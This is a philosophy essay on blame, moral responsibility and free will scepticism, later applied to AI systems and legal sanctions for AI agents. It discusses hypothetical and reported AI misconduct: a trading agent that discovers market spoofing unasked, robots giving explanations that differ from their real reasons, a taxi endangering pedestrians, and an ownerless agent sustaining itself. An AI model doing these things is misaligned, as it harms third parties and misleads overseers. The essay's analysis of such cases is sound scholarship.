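Harland also argues that Vargas's test of capacity is redundant. Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a boy who disrupts lessons to look rebellious could have behaved himself. Vargas tells her to consider how the boy would act in similar situations, and to decide which situations count as similar by asking what would make blame effective. She must therefore first find out whether telling off boys like him generally helps. Once she knows that, she can decide whether to tell him off without imagining any other situations. Harland adds that the test reverses the usual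 order of explanation. Most people think the boy is open to blame partly because he was free to behave, whereas on Vargas's account he counts as free because it is good policy to blame boys like him.

A revisionist can answer that setting a standard is different from applying it. Examiners may set the pass mark in a driving test with road safety in mind, but they still have to see whether a particular learner can park. Similarly, the teacher may know that telling off rowdy boys helps when they can control themselves, and still not know whether this boy can. He may be shouting because he is going deaf. She could find out by watching him on other days and with other teachers, which is roughly what Vargas's similar situations amount to in practice. This seems enough to keep the test about individuals, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the order of explanation, because Vargas does let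 the usefulness of blame determine how much freedom is enough. As a revisionist he is entitled to change the ordinary idea of freedom, but Harland is probably right that the change is bigger than Vargas admits.

### Blaming people who will not change

Suppose Graham is two weeks from retirement, finds criticism funny and will never improve. Nobody else in the office needs the lesson. A critic can accept that blame does good in general and still ask why it is right to blame Graham.

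Vargas would justify blame by the good the practice does overall, even when blaming a particular person doesn't improve them. Football's handball rule would be much less useful if referees waived the free kick for players who were past learning from it. Similarly, if colleagues stopped blaming anyone who ignored blame, everyone would have a reason to ignore it. On this view, Graham is blameworthy because of what he did and what he was capable of, and the good done by the practice explains why blame should depend on those things.

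The reply needs to distinguish people who won't respond to moral considerations from people who can't. Vargas argued in 2010 that we ought not to blame psychopaths for harming others. He says they don't distinguish moral norms from conventions and other people's hostility has little effect on them, so blame is unlikely to make them internalise moral norms. Graham, when he is about to retire, may be just as hard to influence, but his tact with clients suggests that he has a capacity psychopaths lack. The capacity test therefore seems to be needed after all.

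Some retributivists will still be dissatisfied. Michael Moore holds that the good punishment achieves is simply that someone who deserves it gets it. Vargas can't justify punishment this way, and free will sceptics would object if he did.

Sceptics are more likely to share Nadine Elzein's 2013 worry that Vargas would have us treat wrongdoers merely as means to other people's improvement. Harland, otherwise a severe critic of Vargas, defends him here by arguing that wrongdoers have also benefited from the practice, because they live among people whom earlier praise and blame have made less violent and more honest. That is a fair answer in Graham's case, since he has spent years among considerate colleagues. It is weaker for a pupil from a deprived home who has been blamed a great deal and shown little consideration. Harland's teacher believes that telling off such pupils makes them behave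 worse. If the teacher is right, Vargas can exempt them, but many people get more blame than benefit without being made worse by it, and his model seems to leave them with a reasonable complaint.

### Responding to reasons as a skill

Victoria McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, gives a different account of what wrongdoers deserve. She starts with a puzzle about people who are able to respond to moral reasons but ignore them. Many philosophers treat this ability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A fragile glass sometimes survives a fall by chance. But if Graham ignored Tess's feelings by chance, he seems more unlucky than blameworthy. If he was too lazy to think about them, we can ask whether he was able to overcome his laziness, and the same puzzle arises.

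McGeer replies that the ability to respond to reasons is more like a skill. She draws on Gilbert Ryle's distinction between skills and habits. Someone acting from habit does the same thing each time, whereas someone exercising a skill is still learning and adjusts each attempt based on earlier ones. Skills come in degrees and need practice to keep up, as people discover when they try to speak a language they knew as children. They also need feedback. A target shooter can get it from the target, but a speaker needs other people, because speaking a language means following norms that its speakers share and gradually change.

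According to McGeer, responding to moral reasons is a social skill too, because moral reasons largely concern how we should treat one another, and we work that out together. People who blame someone give him feedback and call for a reply, and the exchange can make either side better at recognising what matters. If things go well, Graham sees that he had no good reason to mock Tess, feels sorry and undertakes to do better. His colleagues then forgive him, which makes him more confident that he can do better. If he instead tells them angrily that Tess enjoys the joke, they will have to argue about it, and his colleagues might be the ones who need to change their minds.

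In the actual story, the exchange ended early. Graham neither defended himself nor admitted anything, and his colleagues let the matter drop when the jokes stopped. McGeer's view suggests that they left the exchange unfinished and should say something about the stammer.

For McGeer, Graham can be responsible even if he wasn't fully sensitive to Tess's feelings at the time. A responsible agent needs only to be susceptible to what she calls the "scaffolding power" of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and to experience them as a form of moral address. Blame can then help to create the sensitivity it seems to require. McGeer denies that this makes responsibility a matter of convention, like fashion. If responsibility were conventional, the animals that courts once tried would have been responsible wherever people thought they were. She thinks that a person's susceptibility to moral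 address is a real feature of that person, whatever others believe.

McGeer reinterprets the phrase "you could have done otherwise" in the same spirit. When Tess's friends say it to Graham, they are telling him that he is capable of doing better and urging him to do it. On this basis, she would answer the question about desert by asking whether Graham deserves the feedback he needs to develop and keep his ability to respond to reasons. She thinks that withholding it fails to respect people as persons. So his colleagues may have a reason to speak up even two weeks before he retires, provided that criticism could still influence him.

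A free will sceptic can accept nearly all of this. Saying that Graham deserves feedback is quite different from saying that he deserves to suffer, and it doesn't depend on his being the ultimate source of his character. Pereboom would want the feedback given without moral anger. McGeer thinks that emotional sensitivity probably plays a large part in making people responsive to moral demands, so she might doubt that calmer feedback would work as well. That is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between people. Graham, for example, noticed when his colleagues stopped having lunch with him, but he might have ignored polite criticism.

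### Compliance or understanding

Graham might also change for the wrong reason. In *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* (2023), Gogoshin asks whether people who are susceptible to others' reactions will end up doing the right thing because of those reactions. Graham, for example, could become thoroughly considerate because he hates disapproval. Gogoshin thinks McGeer's answer is sophisticated but fails. It recognizes that moral knowledge is social and that moral motivation is fragile. But in Gogoshin's view, McGeer has redefined sensitivity to moral reasons to fit our practices of praise and blame, and has overlooked people's capacity for genuine sensitivity to those reasons.

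McGeer's best defence is her requirement that people experience blame as moral address. Graham saw his colleagues as touchy people he would be wise not to annoy, so he responded to the threat to his lunches and not to their point about Tess. McGeer can therefore agree with Gogoshin that Graham's compliance is not what blame should achieve. She can add that hardly anyone learns what cruelty is without other people's reactions. A child may begin by wanting her mother to stop frowning and only later come to care about the brother she pinched. Her first motive doesn't show that her later concern is fake.

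This defence works less well for someone who understands why he is blamed but isn't moved by the reason. Imagine that Graham fully accepts that he humiliated Tess. He can explain why it was wrong and feels ashamed when his colleagues bring it up. But when he moves to an office where nobody objects, he gradually goes back to his old jokes. He experienced the blame as moral address, and it restrained him for as long as it lasted. McGeer could say that his skill has weakened from disuse, like a language he no longer speaks. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Tess's feelings ever moved him without other people's disapproval. Gogoshin's distinction seems real here, even if most people's motives are too mixed for anyone to apply it with confidence.

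Some audiences undermine people's moral agency. *Scaffolding Bad Moral Agents* (2025) examines two examples, street gangs and online communities of incels, men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. A new gang member who learns to despise weakness may be very sensitive to what the other members admire and condemn, and may learn how to behave from their contempt. McGeer can reply that the gang trains him badly, and that her view allows people to challenge norms they find objectionable. But to see what was wrong with the gang's norms, he would need some grasp of moral reasons that didn't come from the gang. He might have learned it from someone else, such as his grandmother, so this doesn't refute the idea that other people build our moral abilities. It does mean that blame cultivates moral agency only when the people doing the blaming are roughly right about what matters.

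Vargas can say that the gang member's surroundings have reduced his capacity to detect certain considerations. That might excuse him to some extent, and it gives the rest of us a reason to change those surroundings. It also makes the success of Vargas's model depend on the quality of our practice of blaming. If people mostly blame one another for breaking petty rules, they may become very responsive to those rules.

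Gogoshin recommends keeping the idea of genuine sensitivity to moral reasons as it is, and accepting a gap between it and what our practices of holding people responsible require. On this view, Graham's colleagues can rightly hold him responsible even if this doesn't teach him why he should have left Tess alone. He might learn more if Tess told him what Fridays were like for her.

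## The case for extending blame to AI systems

A driverless taxi turns into a side street without slowing down, and Yusuf, who is halfway across, has to jump out of its way. He shouts that it could have killed him. He tells the people at the bus stop what it did, and that evening he deletes the taxi firm's app. The car had detected him but drove on because it ranks getting passengers home quickly above the safety of people on foot.

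Many people would say that Yusuf's blame was pointless. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2024) uses the example of a self-driving car with these priorities and argues that we have some reason to blame it. Altehenger and Menges don't think the car deserves to suffer, so a free will sceptic can take their argument seriously without abandoning scepticism.

### What blame is for

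Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Blaming people has several valuable functions.
2. If blame would still fulfil enough of these functions when we aim it at a new kind of target, we have some reason to extend it to that kind of target.
3. Blame would still fulfil enough of them when we aim it at AI systems.
4. We therefore have some reason to blame AI systems.

Altehenger and Menges use "function" to mean only a good effect of blame. In support of the first premise, they point out that many philosophers have tried to show that blame can be appropriate even if determinism is true. If blame achieved nothing, those philosophers should have been happy to give it up. In the second premise, they deliberately claim only a pro tanto reason, which is one that counts in favour of blaming but that other reasons can outweigh. "Enough" means enough for blame still to have a point, and they don't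 define it more exactly.

The argument covers only AI systems that are agents in List's minimal sense. Altehenger and Menges assume that many existing systems qualify. Meeting this standard doesn't settle whether to blame them, since toddlers and many animals meet it too. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, which they defend one function at a time.

They also leave open exactly what blame is. It may be open anger, private resentment, or calmly unfriending someone on social media. This makes the third premise easier to defend, because a car could be a sensible target for some of these reactions even if not for others.

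### Retribution and correction

One possible function of blame is retribution, which means giving guilty people what they deserve. Altehenger and Menges set it aside because they don't think harming the guilty is good in itself, and because they doubt that blame can harm an AI system anyway. To harm the system, they suggest, blame would have to cause it bad experiences, frustrate its desires, set back its interests or lower its quality of life. The car presumably feels nothing when Yusuf shouts. It may want, in some thin sense, to reach the station by six, but his shouting doesn't interfere with that, and it is unclear whether a car has interests or a quality of life. They admit that this reasoning is sketchy, and they apply it only to present systems and those of the foreseeable future. Free will sceptics lose nothing by setting retribution aside here, because they have already given it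 up for people.

Blame can also change what its target does next. For this to work with an AI system, the system must recognise blame as blame and have a mechanism for changing its behaviour in response. Altehenger and Menges describe two such mechanisms. In one, the car registers complaints like Yusuf's, and a human supervisor reviews them and adjusts the car's priorities if the complaints are justified. In the other, the firm first trains the car on many examples of blame, and the car then learns from new ones by itself.

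*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an article in The Gradient about military machines, argues that robots working among people will need to learn from moral criticism as people do, because they will meet situations that nobody planned for. It calls the state that would make this possible "machine guilt". The robot would represent an act as wrong, along with how serious the wrong was, and revise its assessment of the acts open to it. Human guilt corrects mistakes in a similar way, but machine guilt need not be painful. The article also reports Noah Goodall's proposal for teaching cars how to behave in a crash. People would score the outcomes of real and simulated crashes and near misses as morally better or worse, and a neural network would learn from the scores.

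Altehenger and Menges suggest that correction might work even better on machines than on people. Weakness of will can't stop a machine from acting on a lesson it has learned, and a well-programmed machine wouldn't respond to criticism by blaming somebody else. The first claim seems too strong. A car may learn to stop for a man with shopping bags and still not stop for a child on a scooter, and experiments on training language models give other reasons to doubt that a correction always has the intended effect.

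The supervised mechanism raises a different doubt, because if the supervisor does all the moral thinking, Yusuf's anger achieves no more than a polite fault report would. Blame adds something only if the system itself can tell what the anger is about. Even a person can easily miss this, as Graham did when he stopped mocking his trainee's spelling and then mocked a cleaner's stammer.

### Functions that ask less of the target

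Blame can start a conversation about what was wrong with an act. The wrongdoer can then explain himself, learn how others see what he did and ask for forgiveness. To take full part in such a conversation, an AI system would have to explain and justify its decisions, understand people who challenge them, and learn from the challenge. Altehenger and Menges, who finished their paper not long after the release of ChatGPT, doubted that any existing system could do this. Even designers often couldn't tell why a system had reached one conclusion rather than another.

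Language models have since become much better at discussing their own conduct, but they may not be giving the real reasons for it. In *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, Champagne warns that a robot can act on one set of principles and report another. He quotes roboticists who note that the parts of a system that produce trusted explanations need not be the parts that do the job well. *Should Care Robots Answer?*, a 2026 article on AI-based care robots, includes sincerity and an orientation towards moral standards in its account of answerability, and finds that current machines can be answerable only within limits. A taxi that apologised fluently to Yusuf but drove the same way the next day would, at the least, not be sincere.

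Altehenger and Menges have a fallback argument that doesn't depend on better machines. People still discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders and German Nazis, although the wrongdoers are dead and can't answer. These discussions help the living see what was wrong and avoid repeating it. Similarly, as long as the taxi has done something worth discussing, Yusuf and the people at the bus stop can talk about how it drives, and perhaps understand better what drivers owe pedestrians.

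Protest requires equally little of its target. By shouting, Yusuf declares that the car's treatment of him was unacceptable. Matthew Talbert, whom Altehenger and Menges cite, holds that such protest is largely for the protester and his fellow sufferers, and we can protest against a dictator who will never hear of it. Yusuf can't expect his protest to bring about the moral formation that Pereboom hopes for, because the car doesn't understand him. But he can still protest for the sake of his own integrity, as Ruth could when Martin knocked her off her bicycle.

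Blame also shows other people what the blamer values. David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas have argued that it signals commitment to a norm and readiness to enforce it. The signal is fairly reliable because blame is often almost automatic and hard to fake. The people at the bus stop learn that Yusuf cares about road safety, and perhaps something about how he drives. Altehenger and Menges also imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner who objects shows solidarity with the neglected customers, whether or not the robot understands her.

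The last function of blame that Altehenger and Menges consider is managing relationships. On T. M. Scanlon's account, blaming someone is roughly recognizing that they have damaged a relationship and changing one's attitudes accordingly. Something can be a party to such a relationship if it can make decisions and can meet the relationship's standards regularly and not by accident. Altehenger and Menges use the example of Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. If Stevens drew up careless staff plans, his employer might give the job to somebody else. They then imagine an AI system in his place. For a long time it prioritizes the staff plan, as its users trained it to do, but then it starts neglecting the plan to search the internet for deals. The users stop relying on the system and order a new one.

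Altehenger and Menges count this as blame. They say the same of donors who give Greenpeace less money after one of its activists injures two spectators while parachuting into a football stadium. Yusuf did something similar when he deleted the app, although his objection may have been to the firm. The staff-planning system is the least convincing of their examples, because dropping it seems like an ordinary commercial response, similar to returning faulty goods. People also stop relying on a kettle that leaks. Scanlon's conditions exclude the kettle because it makes no decisions, but users could replace the staff-planning system with the same attitude.

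### Blame for the benefit of bystanders

Protest and signalling work largely through their effect on the people who witness them. A critic might object that Yusuf isn't really blaming the car and is only using it to tell the bus queue something about himself. Altehenger and Menges reply that a lot of blame between humans is like this. People complain about a colleague to their friends more often than they confront the colleague, and we still say they blame him.

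The colleague, though, could have understood the complaint if he had heard it, and so could the slaveholders when they were alive. An audience also isn't enough to make blame sensible. If a falling branch had nearly hit Yusuf, the people at the bus stop would have been just as willing to listen, but protesting against the branch would have been silly. Something about the target has to make the protest appropriate, even if the target never understands it. Altehenger and Menges can cite the car's priorities, which a branch doesn't have.

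In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that an AI system's behaviour, like a person's, can express a lack of good will. They compare a woman who steps on your foot because somebody pushed her with one who does it to hurt you. The pain is the same, but only the second act expresses something bad about the person's will. They also describe Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night he comes across a man lying in a narrow lane. He can't drive around him, stopping would take time and nobody is watching, so he runs him over. His act expresses complete indifference to moral considerations. In extending this idea to AI systems, Altehenger and colleagues follow Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who explain the quality of someone's will in terms of their desires.

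If they are right, Yusuf's blame is about the car and not only for the benefit of the people in the bus queue. But the blame they have in mind is mild, a negative moral judgement and disapproval without resentment or anger. It would justify Yusuf in thinking the car ruthless, but not necessarily in shouting at it. It also matters that Travis presumably could have cared about the man in the lane. A car that cannot represent moral considerations also lacks good will, but only as a spreadsheet does, and few people would call a spreadsheet ruthless. The argument is stronger for systems that can represent such considerations but give them no weight.

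Caruso and Pereboom, who accept attributability for people, could accept this sort of blame for machines without changing their minds about desert.

### Making sense and being blameworthy

Altehenger and Menges argue mainly that it makes sense to blame the car. They think this could be true without the car being blameworthy, and vice versa. For example, scolding a child may do enough good to be permissible even if the child isn't fully blameworthy, and blaming someone who is fully blameworthy could be pointless.

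They hold that blame is fully appropriate only when it is permissible, fitting and deserved, and that this requires a blameworthy target. List's view gives them some hope that future AI systems will qualify, but they also consider the possibility that none ever will. People usually object to blaming someone who isn't blameworthy because blame hurts, and it is unfair to hurt someone who doesn't deserve it. If blame can't hurt the car, this objection doesn't apply.

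For free will sceptics, harshly blaming a human always needs a special justification, because it hurts someone who doesn't deserve to be hurt. Shouting at the taxi might therefore need less justification than shouting at Martin, even though Martin is much more likely to learn from it. This comparison assumes that AI systems can't suffer.

Blaming AI systems faces objections even if it is harmless. Altehenger and colleagues say that blaming something that isn't blameworthy would be unfitting even if it did good overall, much as it is unfitting to be amused by a joke that isn't funny. Another worry is that blaming the machine draws attention away from the designer or company that is really at fault. Altehenger and Menges accept this worry and give three replies. First, the reason to blame the system can be outweighed, so sometimes we should blame only the company. Second, sometimes nobody else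 is blameworthy, so attention isn't drawn away from anyone. Third, sometimes a victim needs support immediately, when the real culprit isn't available. A stranger who tells Yusuf that the car is a menace can comfort him straight away, whereas the taxi firm may take weeks to answer a letter.

The last reply is reasonable for a single incident. It is less reassuring about the long run, because a firm might be glad if its customers got into the habit of blaming its cars.

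### Starting from how people hold one another responsible

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Daniel Tigard (2021) starts from how people already hold one another responsible. He draws on David Shoemaker, who ties each of three kinds of moral responsibility to a different feature of an agent. Attributability concerns character, answerability concerns judgements about what is worth doing, and accountability concerns regard for other people. Someone can have one of these features and lack another, and Tigard suggests that a machine with any of them can be responsible in the corresponding way. A taxi that could say why it chose to keep going might be answerable for nearly hitting Yusuf, even if it has no regard for him and so isn't accountable.

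Tigard concedes that this falls short of the robust responsibility we ascribe to ordinary adults, but it fits well with the sceptics' approach of considering each practice separately. It also partly fits how people respond to robots. The Gradient describes a 2012 experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. Players had to find seven items, and the researchers made sure that everyone found more, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Many players were visibly annoyed and argued with it. Afterwards 65% of them held it accountable to some degree, and none said the same of a vending machine. Most players thought Robovie was acting on its own, but the researchers were secretly controlling it, so the result shows how people are inclined to respond without showing that they are right.

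Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that our praise and blame respond mainly to behaviour, because nobody can observe another person's motives. We praise a man for being helpful and rarely ask whether he was trying to impress the onlookers. Blame also influences behaviour, because it is unpleasant and people want to avoid being blamed again. But that isn't the reason they ignored when they did wrong. In Gogoshin's example, someone breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment may make him keep his next promise, but breaking this one would have been wrong even if the friend had not resented it.

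Gogoshin concludes that our practices pick out and train the capacity to follow moral rules reliably. Acting for moral reasons requires more than this, and many responsible adults may never have done it. A robot that reliably followed the rules would therefore have what makes adults responsible and would count as a member of the moral community. Gogoshin leaves it to engineers to find out whether anyone can build such a robot.

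We can't see motives directly, but we still take them into account when we hold people responsible. A jury, for example, has to infer from behaviour what the defendant intended. Gogoshin accepts that we ask about motives after wrongdoing but objects that people's answers are unreliable. This is a good reason for caution, but we do drop our blame when we learn that someone was pushed.

The account also implies, oddly, that adults who consistently break moral rules aren't responsible, because they lack the capacity to follow them. Gogoshin accepts this for humans. By the same standard, a taxi that endangered every pedestrian wouldn't be responsible for frightening Yusuf, but one that nearly always stopped might be.

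Even if robots can be responsible in this sense, Gogoshin allows that it might never be appropriate to blame them. A robot could apologise and make amends, but it couldn't feel guilty, and its victim might find the apology empty. By 2024 Gogoshin had come to reject blame. Altehenger and Menges, by contrast, think it can make sense to blame a system that isn't responsible at all.

### Holding responsible and being responsible

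Champagne replied to Tigard in 2021 that holding something responsible doesn't make it responsible. We normally blame people because we think they are responsible, and if we find out that they aren't, we stop. He mentions a woman in Quebec who worked as a hospital nurse for 20 years before officials discovered that she seemed to have no nursing degree. They dismissed her because it mattered to them whether she was really a nurse, although the news report gave no sign that she had done the job badly.

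Champagne imagines that Chinese officials arrest an innocent tourist as a spy and demand to know where he has hidden a secret briefcase. He says truthfully that he doesn't know. State television reports that he won't cooperate, and over a billion people blame him. Their blame doesn't make him guilty, and he still doesn't know where the briefcase is. Champagne thinks robots are in the same position because they lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy, no matter how people treat them or how convincing their answers are.

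The tourist example shows that blame can't create the facts that would justify it. This is a serious objection to the view that a robot becomes responsible simply because people treat it as responsible. It is a much weaker objection to Altehenger and Menges, who don't infer that the car is blameworthy from the fact that blaming it does some good. They would have to agree that blaming the tourist is wrong, but they could say it is wrong because it harms an innocent man.

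Forward-looking views can also accept part of Champagne's demand. Yusuf's complaint can teach the car something only if the car really has the ability to learn from it, and public anger would not give it that ability. McGeer makes a similar point about people's susceptibility to moral address. The disagreement is about which features matter. Champagne stresses that robots have no "skin in the game", since they have nothing vital to gain or lose. That could rule out punishment, which he thinks must make its target suffer. It is less obvious that something must be able to suffer before it can learn why pedestrians matter.

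Champagne would answer that a machine can respond to its surroundings without responding to reasons. Iron, for example, reliably responds to damp by rusting, without understanding that it is wet. He is right to warn that good behaviour doesn't prove moral understanding. But he also gives weight to intuitions that favour flesh over machinery, while admitting that we may not know why flesh matters. A sceptic who asks what each practice requires can reasonably want a better explanation.

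### Machines with a designed past

Engineers chose the taxi's priorities, or at least chose the training that produced them. Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that this rules out moral responsibility even for a robot with every capacity that a moral agent needs. They rely on Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends partly on an agent's history, so two agents could have the same abilities and values today and only one might be autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots have the wrong sort of history because they are products of engineering.

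Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, compares design to covert manipulation. A machine may choose what to do, but its designers have already settled the beliefs and desires it chooses from. Companies are artificial too, yet Courtenage thinks they can be responsible because their decisions draw on the free choices of their human members. He concedes that if designers specified a future machine only in very abstract terms, their influence might be weak enough to leave it responsible for what it did.

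This concession turns the objection into one of degree. Gogoshin argues that people are weakly programmed too, since parents and neighbours condition them through praise and blame from early childhood. People can still change course, which is what matters, and a sufficiently complex robot might be able to do the same. Gogoshin also cites Susan Wolf, who argues that someone whose character makes her incapable of cruelty still deserves praise for her kindness.

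Pereboom's case of Plum, a man whom neuroscientists programmed to reason egoistically, further challenges the objection. Hakli and Mäkelä need a difference between engineering and an ordinary upbringing that would make only the ordinarily raised agent responsible. Pereboom finds none, so he can agree that the taxi doesn't deserve blame and say the same of Travis. A defender of Mele can reply that manipulation is special, but that is a claim about what people deserve, and forward-looking practices don't depend on desert.

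On Vargas's agency cultivation model, an agent's capacity depends on how well it can respond to moral considerations, not on where it got this ability. Many people have good manners because their parents deliberately taught them. Similarly, if a designed taxi could learn from blame to give proper weight to pedestrians' safety, its origin in a factory wouldn't by itself be a reason to exempt it from blame.

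The taxi's history could still matter for more practical reasons. Engineers may have built it to apologise whenever anyone complains but never change its behaviour, in which case we could learn from its design that blaming it would be pointless. They may also be able to restore its old priorities overnight, so whatever it learned from Yusuf would last only as long as they allowed. And Vargas could support a rule that excuses agents whom others have secretly manipulated, if such a rule made people more responsive to moral considerations overall. That would be a reason to consider history in some cases, but not to exempt every designed agent from blame.

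## Sanctioning AI agents without blaming them

Deterrence requires less of its target than blame does. A driver who cares nothing about pedestrians may still slow down for a speed camera. Some legal scholars therefore want to stop asking whether AI agents are blameworthy and instead give them something that can be taken away as a penalty.

Suppose Ingrid, who imports coffee, tells an AI agent to make as much money as it can by trading coffee futures. After a few weeks the agent discovers spoofing. It places large orders, waits for other traders to react, cancels the orders before anyone can accept them, and profits from the change in price. If Ingrid did this on purpose, she would be committing a crime, but she didn't intend it and could not reasonably have foreseen it. The case is plausible. Arbel and colleagues cite work by David Byrd in which AI trading agents discovered, without anyone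 asking them to, a related fraud that involves driving up a price and then selling.

In *‘Hard AI Crime’*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) use a trading agent like Ingrid's as their main example of a hard AI crime, by which they mean an intentional act by an AI agent that would be a crime if a human did it, and for which no human is criminally responsible. They don't think the agent is responsible either, because it can respond to reasons of self-interest but not to moral ones. So in their view the law is failing to deter these acts, rather than failing to punish someone guilty, and it could deter them without finding anyone to blame.

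### The price of manipulation

Nerantzi and Sartor take their method from the economic theory of crime, which Gary Becker developed in the late 1960s. On this theory, people commit crimes when they expect to gain more than they lose, and the expected loss from a sanction is its size multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Critics object that real offenders are much less calculating, and that a state that set punishments purely for deterrence would violate people's rights. Hegel compared such punishment to raising a stick at a dog. Nerantzi and Sartor accept both objections for humans but not for machines. They point out that engineers build some agents to weigh gains and losses in exactly this way, and they assume that machines have no moral rights. They call an agent built this way a *machina economica*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory.

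The basic condition for deterring it is:

chance of detection × sanction > gain

The gain is how much more the agent would make by breaking the law than by obeying it. If spoofing brings in an extra 100 and the authorities catch one offender in five, the sanction must be above 500, because a sanction of 500 would cost the agent 100 on average, which only cancels out the gain. A sanction of 150 is larger than the gain, but it would cost the agent only 30 on average. The sanction includes any profit the authorities take back, so they could confiscate the 100 and add a fine of more than 400.

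Agents that can change their identity make this harder. If half of the agents authorities detect escape by taking a new name, the chance of being sanctioned falls to 0.1, and the sanction must rise above 1,000.

Nerantzi and Sartor's own example uses smaller numbers. Manipulation earns the agent 10, or 8 if the authorities detect it, because detection harms the agent's reputation. Honest trading earns 2. With a 20% chance of detection, manipulation earns 9.6 on average, so the agent manipulates. A sanction of 100 for detected manipulation lowers that average to −10.4, so the agent trades honestly.

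Any sanction above 38 would have been enough here, but even a sanction of 100 could fail in other conditions. If manipulation earned 30 one week and nothing else changed, it would be worth 9.6 on average despite the sanction, and the agent would go back to it. The same would happen if the agent found a way to lower its chance of detection below about 8%.

Nerantzi and Sartor advise governments against responding with an enormous sanction. Authorities sometimes accuse an innocent agent by mistake. Breaking a rule is also sometimes right, for example in an emergency, and an agent with no moral sense can recognise such a case only by calculating that the benefit outweighs even a stiff sanction. They admit that this is an imperfect substitute for judgement. It seems worse than that, because the self-interested agent in their model counts only benefits to its user. It would break the rule whenever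 Ingrid's profit was large enough, even if there were no emergency.

### Deterrence or design

Nerantzi and Sartor describe the sanction as a disadvantage that the agent weighs before it acts, not as retribution afterwards. Researchers in the *AI Crime* project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law similarly propose building an "AI deterrence formula" into agents in advance. They compare AI agents to children, who may intend what they do without being culpable. They would punish only people, namely those who fail to build in such a mechanism or who carelessly leave decisions to agents.

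This may not be deterrence. Engineers could write a penalty of 100 for spoofing into the agent's goals, and the agent would then avoid spoofing even if no regulator ever fined anyone. Alternatively, they could build an agent that looks after Ingrid's money, reads the rules and estimates how often the regulator catches offenders. Unlike the first agent, this one would be responding to a threat, because it would behave better if the government doubled the fine and worse if it closed the regulator's office.

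Nerantzi and Sartor seem to want both deterrence and built-in compliance. Their agent estimates its chance of detection, and they say that deterrence works only if someone is likely to enforce the sanction. But they would also require whoever deploys an agent to install a compliance mechanism, and they would accept one that rules out unlawful acts. They call an agent with such a mechanism a *machina legalis*.

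If engineers can build a prohibition into an AI agent, it is hard to see why they should use sanctions instead. Nerantzi and Sartor answer that an agent has to weigh gains and losses anyway, so adding sanctions to that calculation is simpler than building a second mechanism. They add that the law is sometimes meant to encourage people to break a rule and pay. American law, for example, generally lets a company break a contract and pay damages when this is cheaper for everyone than keeping it. This is a good reason to use sanctions for breach of contract, but a weak one for market manipulation, which Nerantzi and Sartor want to stop altogether. For crimes like that, a prohibition looks better if engineers can make it reliable.

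Free will sceptics have a further reason to prefer design to threats. A threat works only if the authorities sometimes carry it out, and then somebody suffers a loss that sceptics think nobody deserves. When engineers build a goal into an agent beforehand, there is no such loss to justify.

### What an agent has to lose

In Nerantzi and Sartor's model, the user bears the loss, which influences the agent because its job is to protect her money. That won't work for an agent without a user. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner dies. When it harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue.

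Leibo and colleagues use maritime law as a model for sanctioning AI agents. Ships can do great damage, and their owners are often far away or hidden behind a chain of companies. Courts therefore let claimants sue the ship itself. If no owner comes forward to pay, the court can sell the ship or its cargo, and nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious for this to work. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's capital or "arrest" its software.

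Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies grant when it is useful, and they argue that societies can grant some of them without the others. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, partly to recognise its place in Māori life, and the river's rights and duties are very different from a ship's. Leibo and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote. It would need an "address", a stable way for others to identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it.

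The comparison with ships supports some uses of sanctions better than others. Selling a ship compensates the victim, and holding it in port keeps it from doing more damage, whatever the ship is like. The threat of arrest may also deter shipowners, but it can't deter ships. To deter an ownerless agent, the court would have to threaten something the agent needs for its goals, and the agent would have to foresee the loss. To be reformed, the agent must also last long enough to learn from the sanction. Leibo and colleagues restrict their proposal to persistent agents that remember past interactions and adapt to them, so it at least covers agents that might be reformed. If such an agent lost half its capital for selling dangerous goods and then began checking its suppliers, that would be a modest kind of reform.

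An agent also can't lose more than it has. If Ingrid's agent controlled only 300, including its profit from spoofing, a fine of 500 would take only 300. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the agent would expect to lose 60 to gain 100.

### A coherent idea that may not be worth it

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch 2019) begins with a program whose creators gave it $100 in bitcoin a week to buy things from an online marketplace for an art exhibition. Its purchases included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

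Abbott and Sarch think punishing such a program could make sense, though many people would see it as no more sensible than hitting a computer when it crashes. The law already punishes companies for harm that results from bad procedures and that nobody can trace to a particular employee, and they argue that it could treat AI systems similarly. Punishment might discourage further harm and express society's condemnation of what happened. Nevertheless, they conclude that it isn't justified, because it would require radical changes to the law and might also confuse people about what guilt is, harm innocent people who depend on the system, and encourage demands for AI rights. They think modest changes to the criminal law for people, along with wider civil liability, would bring substantially the same benefits with fewer drawbacks. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, also prefers to hold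 people liable, but in a different case, where agents hire unsuspecting humans online to carry out parts of a crime.

These conclusions conflict with Nerantzi and Sartor's less than they appear to. Nerantzi and Sartor would keep their sanctions outside criminal law, so no AI agent would be convicted. This would avoid much of the confusion that worries Abbott and Sarch, but it would probably also give up the public condemnation.

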